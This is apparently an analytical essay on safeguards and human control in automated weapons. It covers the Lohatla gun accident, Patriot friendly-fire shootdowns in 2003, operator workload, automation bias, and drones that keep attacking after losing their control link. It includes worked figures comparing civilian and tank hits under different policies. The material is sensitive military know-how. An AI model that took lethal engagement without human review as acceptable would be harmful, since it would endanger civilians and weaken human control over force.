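In October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. An early press account, the Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), described a computerised gun that swung wildly and sprayed hundreds of shells while an officer tried to stop it. The defence minister gave parliament a different account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007).

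Eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, and fired at ground targets up to two kilometres away. It was the battery's first day with live ammunition. The crews had set the guns to manual mode, in which they aimed each gun and then clamped its barrel in position. In electric mode, the barrel moves freely within limits set in a computer. The gun at the right-hand end stopped firing, and technicians repaired it while the others carried on, which Lekota called a normal drill. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left, pointing along the line, and one barrel fired a burst. Nine soldiers were killed and 15 injured.

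Accounts of the burst differ. Lekota wrote that the gun fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports the same number in an eighth of a second, and *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports eight shells in two seconds. One barrel of this gun fires about nine shells a second, so 15 to 20 shots would take roughly two seconds. By any of these accounts, nobody had time to reach a switch, and only a safeguard already in place could have saved the soldiers.

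Jim O'Halloran, of the defence publisher Jane's, disagreed with early commentators who blamed the software. In Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007), he suggests that a jammed shell set off the ammunition and spun the turret, and says this was "not a robot gone out of control". The military board of inquiry found a different mechanical cause. According to *Lekota* (Semono, 2008), a connection broke between the gearbox that turns the gun and a selector lever, apparently the one that switches between hand and motor drive. Engelbrecht reports that the board and the police both ruled out negligence and software.

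Inspectors then found sheared pins in 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type. If those pins had broken before the accident, a random line of eight guns would have included at least one such gun 87 per cent of the time. But another battery had fired 500 to 800 rounds from each of eight guns two days earlier without trouble. A sheared pin was therefore probably not enough by itself to make a gun swing round, and crews could use a damaged gun without noticing anything wrong. This is dangerous in a safety-critical part, because a fault that nobody notices doesn't get repaired.

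A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country. Lekota said the manufacturer had not reported this to South Africa or supplied instructions for correcting the fault. A warning might have led the army to inspect its guns before the exercise.

The main dispute is about a further safeguard. Richard Young, the head of a defence electronics company, told Engelbrecht that information available to him suggested that the end-stops, mechanical barriers that keep a gun from turning outside a set arc, were missing. He said they would also have cut the gun's electrical and hydraulic power. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition member of parliament, similarly asked in Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report* why the gun's fixed safety pins had not limited its arc. If Young is right, only the clamp kept the barrel pointing down the range, so the gun had what the fuze standard terms a single point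 of failure.

Young's evidence has limits. He worked on upgrades to South African air-defence guns in the 1990s and told ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times in trials, once knocking down the poles and rope meant to restrain it. But he did not say that he had examined the gun at Lohatla, and he also suspected the software, which the board later cleared.

The full report could settle whether the end-stops were in place, but the government kept it from the public. In January 2008, Lekota's spokesman said that full publication was unlikely (Mail & Guardian, *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report*, 2008). A later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, confirmed that the report was complete and described the incident as sensitive. The board's published recommendations suggest that it thought the problem went beyond a worn part, because it called for a redesign to make the guns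 safer to handle and for new tests before the army accepted them again. Army Technology later described the cause as a design flaw in an article about an order for spare parts for the guns.

The accident supports the old engineering rule that a dangerous machine needs a second barrier that works when the first one breaks. It is poor evidence about autonomous weapons, because the gun was in manual mode and people had chosen its target. A mechanical stop would have been just as useful in electric mode, where the gun would have relied on limits in a computer.

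### When holding fire is the danger

A mechanical stop would have made the gun at Lohatla safer with almost no drawback, because nobody was attacking the soldiers beside it. In combat, the same kind of gun protects people from aircraft and missiles, so a safeguard that stops it from firing puts them at risk. Hall points out that the United States has long had defensive weapons that can fire on their own, such as the Phalanx gun on its warships, and concludes from their record that such weapons need safeguards against firing too early or at friendly forces. Those safeguards must not leave the ship undefended for long. A missile that comes into view 15 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in 50 seconds, so if a fault shuts the gun down as the missile appears and restarting takes a minute, the gun will be ready ten seconds too late.

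On 25 February 1991, an American Patriot battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, failed to fire at an incoming Iraqi Scud missile. The US General Accounting Office found that a small timing error had grown over more than 100 hours of continuous operation until the radar looked for the missile in the wrong part of the sky. The battery harmed nobody directly, but the Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

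Air-defence designers therefore cannot treat "do not fire" as the safe state for every fault. They can design the system so that a fault blocks only automatic firing, while backup equipment keeps the radar and tracking running and the crew can still decide to launch. Commanders can also place batteries with overlapping areas, so that one can restart while its neighbour covers the gap, though this takes more batteries than most armies have.

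## What an operator can see, decide and stop

When a fault blocks an air-defence system's automatic firing, the crew can still launch by hand but may have less than a minute to decide. A launch button gives the crew only nominal control, meaning a way to approve or stop an attack. Effective control also requires enough information to judge the target, enough time to act, enough understanding of the weapon to know what the button will do, and the authority to use it.

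Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, retells a case from the war over Kosovo in which an operator had the information, time and control he needed to abort an attack. On 17 April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at the reported position of a radar in Serbia. An officer in the aircraft steered the weapon using the picture from its infrared camera. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, he steered the weapon into an empty field. He could do this because the camera showed him a reason to abort and the steering link let him change the weapon's course.

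Hawley, a US Army psychologist, has worked with the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that, in his experience, officials and developers claim to have met the requirement for human control even when it means little more than a "warm body" at the console. He concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

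### Approval and veto

An operator can control attacks by approving them, as with semi-autonomous weapons, or by vetoing them, as with operator-supervised ones. Patriot allows both. In semi-automatic mode a person must authorise each launch, and in automatic mode the system fires unless a person intervenes.

The difference between requiring an operator's approval and giving her only a veto matters most when she does nothing, perhaps because she is busy or has not noticed a problem. A weapon that needs her approval will not fire, even at a valid target, while one that she can only veto will go ahead with the attack. Requiring approval is therefore better when letting a target go does little harm, and a veto may be better when the target is a missile about to hit a ship.

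A veto also requires the operator to watch a system that is nearly always right and catch the rare case in which it is wrong, which people are bad at. Requiring her approval instead avoids this problem only if she examines each target. If she approves everything by habit, she gives no more protection than an operator who never uses her veto.

### Sixty seconds for everything

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, and the crew has to stop it at least 2 kilometres from the ship. The missile covers the 18 kilometres in between in 60 seconds. If the radar takes 10 seconds to establish a steady track, the software 5 seconds to classify it and the interceptor 15 seconds to reach the missile, the crew has 30 seconds to decide whether to fire. Allowing time for a second shot cuts that to about 10 seconds, because it takes about 5 seconds to see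 that the first has missed and another 15 for the second interceptor to reach the missile.

A missile at 900 metres a second covers the same 18 kilometres in 20 seconds, which is less time than the radar, software and interceptor together need. No crew could approve that launch in time, and even a fully automatic system would have to be faster than this one. Detecting the slower missile at 40 kilometres would give the crew another 67 seconds. A better radar can therefore improve human control more than better launch controls can, although a low-flying missile may stay below the horizon until it is close.

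The crew also has to work out what is going on, and more displays do not always help. Scharre cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, where the control room had some 2,000 alarms. The operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and 20 minutes that another was stuck open.

Operators of uncrewed weapons can sometimes risk waiting. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Larry Lewis, who studied the subject for the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation. He recommends "tactical patience", which can mean letting an uncrewed aircraft move closer for a better look at a possible threat. The army may lose the aircraft, but no crew is at risk and the operator has more time.

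### Ten drones and one operator

An operator can also run out of time because she has too many targets to review. If ten drones each propose a target every two minutes, she receives five proposals a minute. At 15 seconds a review, she needs 75 seconds to review each minute's proposals. After ten minutes she has reviewed 40 of 50 proposals, and the remaining ten will take her another two and a half minutes. A vehicle driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 1.25 kilometres in that time.

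Eight drones would occupy her completely, but only if their proposals arrived at perfectly even intervals. In practice several will arrive together. If they arrive at random and each review takes exactly 15 seconds, queueing theory gives the following averages:

| Drones | Attention needed per minute | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 6 | 45 seconds | 23 seconds |
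| 7 | 53 seconds | 53 seconds |
| 8 or more | 60 seconds or more | Grows without limit |

These figures leave out her other tasks, such as listening to the radio or checking where friendly troops are. A stricter recogniser threshold reduces the load because it produces fewer proposals.

She can also keep up by reviewing each target less carefully. In the invented case with 4 tanks and 96 civilian vehicles, 65 per cent of strikes were correct at the looser setting without an operator's check. A careful operator might reject 80 per cent of the civilian vehicles the recogniser accepted and mistakenly reject 10 per cent of the tanks it accepted. That would raise the share of correct strikes to 89 per cent. A rushed operator who approved every tank but rejected 10 per cent of the civilian vehicles would raise it to 68 per cent.

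If the drones need the operator's approval, they have not carried out any of the ten attacks still waiting in the queue after ten minutes, but if she has only a veto and the drones do not wait for her, they may already have carried out all ten. At the looser setting, between three and four of those attacks would have hit civilian vehicles.

### How much damage before somebody intervenes

Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's policies for autonomous weapons, uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing weapon can do before a person corrects it. This depends on the warhead, the surroundings, how quickly the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long people take to intervene.

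The number of wrong attacks is roughly the rate of wrong attacks multiplied by the time the operator takes to notice and stop them, up to the limit of the ammunition. If a drone with eight missiles hits a wrong target every two minutes and its operator needs ten minutes to stop it, it makes five wrong attacks. Twenty drones with the same software fault would make 100. An operator who has to approve each attack may approve the first wrong one, but she can refuse the next once she sees the result.

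Scharre applies this to weapons that attack radars. The HARM missile and the Harpy loitering munition can each destroy only one wrong target, though the Harpy can search for far longer. A reusable drone that chose its own targets could keep attacking wrong ones until it ran out of missiles. Requiring an operator to approve each target would limit the damage, even if the drone used the same faulty target recogniser.

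He is more concerned with the size of failures than with their number, and he concedes that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. If each failure does ten times as much damage but failures occur less than a tenth as often, the autonomous weapon causes less harm on average. An army could still reasonably prefer the human-controlled weapon, with its more frequent but smaller failures, because 100 wrong strikes in ten minutes may start or widen a war.

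Human intervention can also do harm. Hawley warns that a crew facing many ballistic missiles at once could be too slow if it checked every decision. Scharre makes a similar point about chess, where a person and a program together can play better than either alone, but when they have only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person adds nothing and may introduce mistakes. The air-defence crew in the first calculation had 60 seconds for the whole engagement.

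In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) object to supervising each action. They argue that "meaningful human control", a common phrase in debates about autonomous weapons, implies micromanaging machines that have little autonomy. They would model the relationship on military command, in which an officer states the aim, the constraints and the acceptable risk, then leaves subordinates to carry out the order. This would solve the workload problem, because the commander sets limits once instead of reviewing five targets a minute. However, a target-recognition system that responds only to appearance cannot tell, as a lieutenant can, when an order no longer serves its purpose. Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several principles of this style of command.

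### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reports that the United States and four allies deployed about 60 Patriot fire units. The units' job was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. Shooting down aircraft was not one of their general tasks, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

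Late on 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado's descent matched them.

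Military aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio query and should have protected the Tornado. The Tornado did not answer the battery's encrypted query, most likely because its IFF equipment had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The Defense Science Board says that the encrypted system had performed poorly in many exercises, and that it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the system permanently.

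The crew could not easily check the software's classification of the Tornado. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and did not see the wider air picture. The crew had also been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

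Accounts differ on how long the crew could have waited. The British inquiry puts the time to decide at about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts three minutes between the classification and the aircraft's destruction. These figures may measure different intervals, since the three minutes include the interceptor's flight.

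American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American military found the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. The crew had the authority to hold fire but did not have enough information to see why it should.

Shortly afterwards, an American F-16 destroyed a Patriot radar, killing nobody. FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* reports that the Patriot had targeted the aircraft first. The Defense Science Board says that the battery was mistaken for an enemy one. Other pilots also worried about Patriot. Nathan White, a US Navy F/A-18 pilot, had written about the air routes that kept pilots clear of the army's Patriot batteries, according to UPI (2003).

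On 2 April a Patriot missile killed White near Karbala, CBS News reported. Hawley explains how a safeguard contributed to his death. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes that the interceptor's seeker found no missile and locked on to White's aircraft.

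The officer had the means and the authority to prevent the launch, but he either did not know or had forgotten what his order would do. A display that labelled the switch "fire automatically" instead of "ready" might have prevented the mistake.

Other accounts explain the error differently. According to a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report cited by Brookings, Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny". The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays a military finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley, who had read the investigators' reports and interviewed people who knew the system, explains the launch in more detail. If the military finding is also right, it weakens Scharre's argument that different people tend to make different mistakes.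 These operators probably had similar training and saw data with the same error.

An army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, takes a similar view of accidents in his study of the Tornado. He uses the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's method, which treats an operator's error as a product of the conditions in which the operator works. On that approach, a reprimand would not fix the confusing switch for the next officer.

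### Two of eleven engagements

American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so Hawley gives a friendly-fire rate of 18 per cent. With so few engagements, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent, and one fewer friendly-fire engagement would have reduced the rate to 10 per cent. The rate shows that there was a serious problem, but it is a poor basis for predicting friendly fire in another war.

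Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so Patriot shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 flights. This second figure measures the risk to a pilot on each flight, so a commander deciding whether to trust a Patriot launch would use the first figure instead.

The two figures differ so much because there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. The Defense Science Board estimates that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

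### What the army found and changed

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's organisation for help keeping operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley and his colleagues traced the accidents to decisions made years earlier. Developers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators without checking whether people could do it. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles, but developers did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training did not include the warnings. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 made the army more confident, and it then reduced its crews' training and experience. The crews practised fixed drills, which prepared them poorly for a false track.

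Hawley had warned of such problems in an unpublished paper in 1992. He says a specialist on the army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

After White's death, the Air Force first barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft but left too little time to stop most ballistic missiles, and Hawley says it in effect took Patriot out of the war. By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

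The army later found a compromise. According to the manual that Brookings cites, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, while they usually engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. The rule gives people more control where friendly aircraft are most at risk and keeps automation where time is shortest. However, the rule depends on correct classification. The software misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which crews usually engage automatically.

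The army also began to train crews on incidents like those of 2003 and to teach them how to question the software's classification. But in a 2006 trial of new software, crews repeated many of the same errors, even with a new command post meant to give officers a better picture of the sky. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the army had since corrected the problems, but Hawley reported a year later that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley is probably the more reliable source because he had worked with the system and its crews for decades.

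He still supports automatic firing against large missile attacks, provided that crews know the system can be wrong and become real experts through practice on difficult cases, and that developers test the weapon with people early enough to change its design. But he also says it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated weapon reliably. If he is right, better training can reduce mistakes, but designers should not count on an operator to catch an error in the last few seconds.

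### When the data were right

An American crew made the opposite mistake fifteen years before the Patriot accidents, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf at the time. Its Aegis combat system correctly recorded an aircraft climbing after take-off and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported a hostile fighter descending towards the ship, and the captain authorised the launch. The Navy's investigators concluded that stress and a fixed expectation of attack had probably led the crew to misread the data.

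The Patriot crews trusted wrong data, whereas the Vincennes crew had correct data and misread it. The captain approved the attack, so a rule requiring human approval would not have saved the airliner. A screen that showed "climbing" might have helped more, since the crew had to infer this from changing altitude figures. Hawley notes that specialists discussed the Vincennes widely, but he found no mention of it in the army's documents on human performance for Patriot.

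Software can also check the operator. The American C-RAM system, which protects bases against rockets and mortar shells, automatically blocks fire into sectors around friendly aircraft. A person still has to confirm each target before the gun shoots. Scharre considers this a good combination because either the software or the operator can prevent an attack. However, an error by either one can also block a necessary shot, and the operator has only seconds to confirm.

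### How readily people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Hawley considers it a main cause of the Patriot accidents. But investigators look closely at launches that go wrong, so we cannot tell from these accidents how often crews accept bad advice. Crews also trusted the software in the nine engagements of real missiles, where too much doubt might have led to deaths.

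*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not apply to a missile crew under fire. It does suggest that a short introduction to a system could increase operators' trust faster than it improves their judgement.

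A more useful test for a particular weapon would insert false targets into realistic exercises with its own crews. Testers could then count how many wrong recommendations the crews reject and how many correct ones. They need both counts because a crew that rejected every recommendation would show no automation bias but would be useless. According to Hawley, the Defense Science Board recommended after the 2003 accidents that Patriot training include confusing scenarios and surprises.

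People sometimes overrule a machine at the right moment. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, and he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected from clouds had caused the alarm. Petrov drew on knowledge of nuclear strategy that the software did not use, and he had minutes to think, which the crew that fired on the Tornado may not have had.

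### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The revised American targeting doctrine describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor it. Its new chapter on the future of targeting adds that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to Bloomberg's report in NDTV. In the doctrine, AI is also expected to shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it.

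The same document warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and its appendix on earlier difficulties with automation says that automation does not replace human thinking. Both warnings fit the Patriot experience. Commanders remain responsible for what they attack. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-assisted decisions but does not provide them.

The Pentagon official who told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions also said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing present practice and the chapter concerns the future, so the statement does not contradict the doctrine. Nor does it establish how much control the person in the loop has. The crew that shot down the Tornado was in the loop, and Hawley thinks monitoring an automated system is the task people do worst.

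AI could also support the person who decides. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg they hoped to see target records automatically checked against public sources such as Google Maps, and any mismatch sent to a person for review. Reviewing each mismatch would take time, so the benefit would depend on how many false warnings the check produced and how many people the armed forces assigned to review them.

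## When the control link is lost

An operator can review a target only while the control link to the weapon is working. The link, which may run over radio, satellite or cable, carries the weapon's pictures to her and her commands back. Hills and distance weaken a radio link, and an enemy can jam it by transmitting on the same frequencies.

If a weapon needs its operator's approval for every attack, jamming the control link also prevents it from attacking. Mission reliability then depends on operator control as well. The hypothetical loitering munition completed 62 per cent of its missions. If it also needs a working link when it finds a target, and has one 60 per cent of the time, its mission reliability falls to 37 per cent.

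Sending more drones helps less than usual because one jammer can cut off all of them. Four drones would have an 85 per cent chance of at least one success if each lost its link independently, but a 59 per cent chance if they all lost it together. In the second case, adding more drones could not raise the chance above 60 per cent.

### What a weapon can do without its operator

Designers have to decide before launch how the weapon will behave if the control link fails. Only some of the options keep it semi-autonomous under the American definitions.

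| After losing the link, the weapon | Category | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Aborts | Semi-autonomous | A jammer protects every target within its range |
| Waits for the link to return | Semi-autonomous | The battery drains and the target may leave |
| Continues to the target the operator chose | Semi-autonomous | Nobody can call off the attack |
| Looks for the rest of a group the operator chose | Disputed | Similar vehicles may not belong to the group |
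| Searches for a new target | Autonomous | Nobody checks the recogniser's choice |

What matters for the category is whether the operator chose the target before the link failed, as with a fire-and-forget missile.

The Department of Defense requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". In that case a weapon without a link has to stop, because it cannot obtain input. Losing contact does not by itself require an abort, so a drone that loses its link halfway through its dive may finish the attack if it is still within its limits. The limits also apply when the link is working, and a drone must stop at the edge of its area unless the operator extends the area.

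Under the first version of the directive, from 2012, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle had to be designed so that, if it lost communications, it would not select and engage targets that an operator had not already chosen. The 2023 text omits this explicit requirement, but its review process covers many of the same cases. A loitering munition that searches for new targets when jammed has an autonomous mode, so it is not exempt from senior review, even if its operators hope never to use that mode.

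If a weapon's operator has only a veto, the weapon can go on attacking after the link is lost, and the operator can no longer stop it. It therefore needs a rule that makes it cease fire when contact is lost. Otherwise, it becomes unsupervised just when the enemy is interfering with it.

### A hundred vehicles and an unreliable link

The case with 4 tanks and 96 civilian vehicles can be used to compare these policies. At a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, the recogniser accepts 3.6 tanks and 1.92 civilian vehicles on average. Suppose the operator, when she can see them, rejects 80 per cent of these civilian vehicles and mistakenly rejects 5 per cent of the tanks. With a perfect link, the weapons then hit 3.6 × 0.95 = 3.42 tanks and 1.92 × 0.20 = 0.38 civilian vehicles.

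Suppose the link works 60 per cent of the time. If the weapons abort whenever it fails, both numbers fall to 60 per cent of their earlier values, or 2.05 tanks and 0.23 civilian vehicles. If they attack without review instead, they also hit 40 per cent of everything the recogniser accepted, which adds 1.44 tanks and 0.77 civilian vehicles, for totals of 3.49 and 1.00.

| Link works | Aborting: tanks hit | Aborting: civilian vehicles hit | Attacking without review: tanks hit | Attacking without review: civilian vehicles hit |
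|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.42 | 0.38 | 3.42 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 3.08 | 0.35 | 3.44 | 0.54 |
| 60% | 2.05 | 0.23 | 3.49 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 1.03 | 0.12 | 3.55 | 1.46 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 3.60 | 1.92 |

As jamming gets worse, a force that aborts loses most of its hits, while a force that attacks anyway hits about as many tanks as before and up to five times as many civilian vehicles.

Attacking without review hits about one extra civilian vehicle for every two extra tanks, so it is the better of the two policies only if hitting a civilian vehicle is less than about 1.9 times as bad as missing a tank. Heavy jamming makes the choice matter more, but that figure is the same in every row of the table where the link sometimes fails, because the recogniser's unreviewed strikes always contain the same mix of tanks and civilian vehicles.

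Designers could also make the recogniser stricter whenever the link fails. At the setting with 70 per cent detection and 0.2 per cent false alarms, the weapons would hit a total of 3.17 tanks and 0.31 civilian vehicles. That is about 50 per cent more tanks than aborting would hit, and 0.08 more civilian vehicles. However, this advantage depends on a false-alarm rate measured somewhere else, and because the weapon is autonomous while the link is down, no operator would notice if the recogniser got worse. In the winter town, where it accepted 60 per cent of tanks and 6 per cent of civilian vehicles, attacking without review would hit 2.33 tanks and 3.00 civilian vehicles, while aborting would hit 1.37 and 0.69.

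These totals assume that each vehicle gets one look, that there are enough weapons, and that the recogniser, the operator and the link fail independently. The assumption about the link is the weakest, because an army puts its jammers near what it wants to protect, so the link will tend to fail around the tanks. If the link worked for only 30 per cent of the tanks but 61 per cent of the civilian vehicles, it would still work about 60 per cent of the time overall, but weapons that abort when they lose the link would hit only 1.03 tanks and 0.24 civilian vehicles.

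The assumption of a single look no longer holds if the drone can wait and try again. If interruptions are short and independent of each other, a drone that tries three times has a 94 per cent chance of reaching its operator, and the totals rise to 3.20 tanks and 0.36 civilian vehicles, nearly as good as with a perfect link. If a jammer runs all day, the later attempts will fail too. A drone could fly back to where it last had contact and send its pictures from there, but the vehicle may have driven off by the time the operator has chosen it.

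### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

A drone with terminal guidance needs its control link only until the operator has selected the target vehicle. This is a middle option between a drone that needs the link until impact and one that picks its own targets.

The link is often worst in the last part of the flight, because a diving drone drops behind trees and buildings and jammers tend to be close to the target. Suppose the link holds until the operator has chosen the target on 90 per cent of flights, but until impact on only 60 per cent. She chooses the target in both of the following cases. If she must also steer until impact, the hypothetical munition succeeds on 37 per cent of its missions. If software that steers as well as she does takes over after she chooses, it succeeds on 56 per cent.

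Ukrainian manufacturers sell this function as a remedy for Russian jamming. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) quotes a sales claim by one of them, TAF Drones, that its module allows precise targeting even if communication fails or the target moves. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that software takes over for the last 500 metres on many drones in the war, but gives no source for the figure.

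The best-known estimate of the benefit comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute. In March 2025 it reported that autonomous navigation in the last part of the flight raised the share of successful attacks from 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. These drone numbers roughly match the success rates, since a hit takes between five and ten drones on average at 10 to 20 per cent and fewer than one and a half at 70 to 80 per cent.

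Still, this is an estimate, not the result of a trial in which the same crews attacked the same kinds of targets with and without the software. Units that receive the new equipment first may also have the best pilots. A success rate also counts hits on the chosen target but not how many drones hit something else.

Newer figures for the HX-2 range from 15 hits in 17 sorties in Lithuania to 5 in 14 missions in Ukraine. The drones in Ukraine lacked some of the planned AI functions, so their results are not a fair test of terminal guidance. They are still a reason not to apply the CSIS range to every drone advertised as AI-guided.

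Software that takes over after a loss of contact is fail-operational. Wood and colleagues call it a fail-safe because it ensures that the mission can still succeed, but it does not protect anyone near the target. A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds, long enough for someone to walk 30 metres into the blast. The officer who steered his weapon away from a church steeple in Serbia could not have done so with a drone that had lost its link at that distance.

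The software can also lose the target. If a tank passes behind a barn and a tractor comes out on the other side, the tracker may follow the tractor instead. The weapon is semi-autonomous by intention, because the operator selected the tank, but if it strikes the tractor, the driver is the victim of an unintended engagement. A designer can program the drone to break off if it loses sight of the target for more than a moment. This makes such mistakes less likely but also lets some tanks escape by moving behind cover.

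Wood and colleagues expect the main problems with these limited systems to be unreliability, unpredictability and targeting mistakes. Their example is the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software can capture fixed targets in an emergency without the operator. The developers trained the software on more than 800,000 image frames, equivalent to between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film. Wood and colleagues doubt that this is enough for a weapon that is likely to kill the people in the vehicles it hits. Hours of film are a crude measure, though, because carefully chosen frames from many places could teach the software more than weeks of footage from one test range. A buyer should therefore ask what the frames contain.

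### A cable instead of a radio

Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones that unwind a thin glass fibre behind them. Pictures and commands travel through the fibre as light, so radio jamming does not affect them, and the link does not fade when the drone drops behind a hill. The operator has a clear picture until impact and can turn the drone away at the last second. Russian forces began using these drones in large numbers in 2024, and Ukrainian forces followed.

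The fibre preserves operator control, but its spool adds weight that could have gone to the battery or the warhead. The fibre can also snag or snap, and it limits how far and how freely the drone can fly. Each drone normally needs its own pilot.

Suppose the fibre stays intact on 85 per cent of flights (an invented figure) and the drone aborts if the fibre breaks. Fibre-guided drones would then hit 2.91 tanks and 0.33 civilian vehicles. Radio-controlled drones that attack without review when jammed hit more tanks, 3.49, but three times as many civilian vehicles. A unit attacking targets a few kilometres away on a road with civilian traffic would do better with fibre. Over longer distances, or with one operator for ten drones, it may not be able to use fibre.

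### Spiderweb and the V2U

In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopter drones in Operation Spiderweb. According to Just Security, the operators selected the final target groups by hand on their screens. Software on the drones let them adjust their flight path after losing the radio signal, identify and rank targets with their cameras, and detonate on impact.

On that description the weapons were probably semi-autonomous, because an operator had selected a row of bombers on a particular airfield, which is a discrete group. Spiderweb was also an easy case for leaving the last stretch of flight to software, because the targets were stationary and almost anything shaped like a bomber on a bomber base is a bomber. But Just Security's account of what the drones could do does not establish how many lost contact and finished on their own, so the damage at the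 airfields cannot be used to test the software.

Russia's V2U loitering munition may go further. Just Security reports that Russia deployed it in February 2025 and that Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous. It can reportedly operate where radio control is impossible and use AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator. If so, it shows the last behaviour in the table of options, searching for new targets by itself.

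This is Ukraine's claim about an enemy weapon. Ukraine has an interest in making Russian drones sound alarming, but it is also well placed to examine the wrecks. Investigators can tell from a wreck that a drone carried a camera and a powerful computer, and perhaps that it had no control radio, but it is harder to tell whether a person had chosen the target before launch. For other weapons too, public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out.

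### Limits set before launch

When nobody can communicate with a weapon in flight, people control it only through decisions they made earlier. Commanders can restrict the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks in advance.

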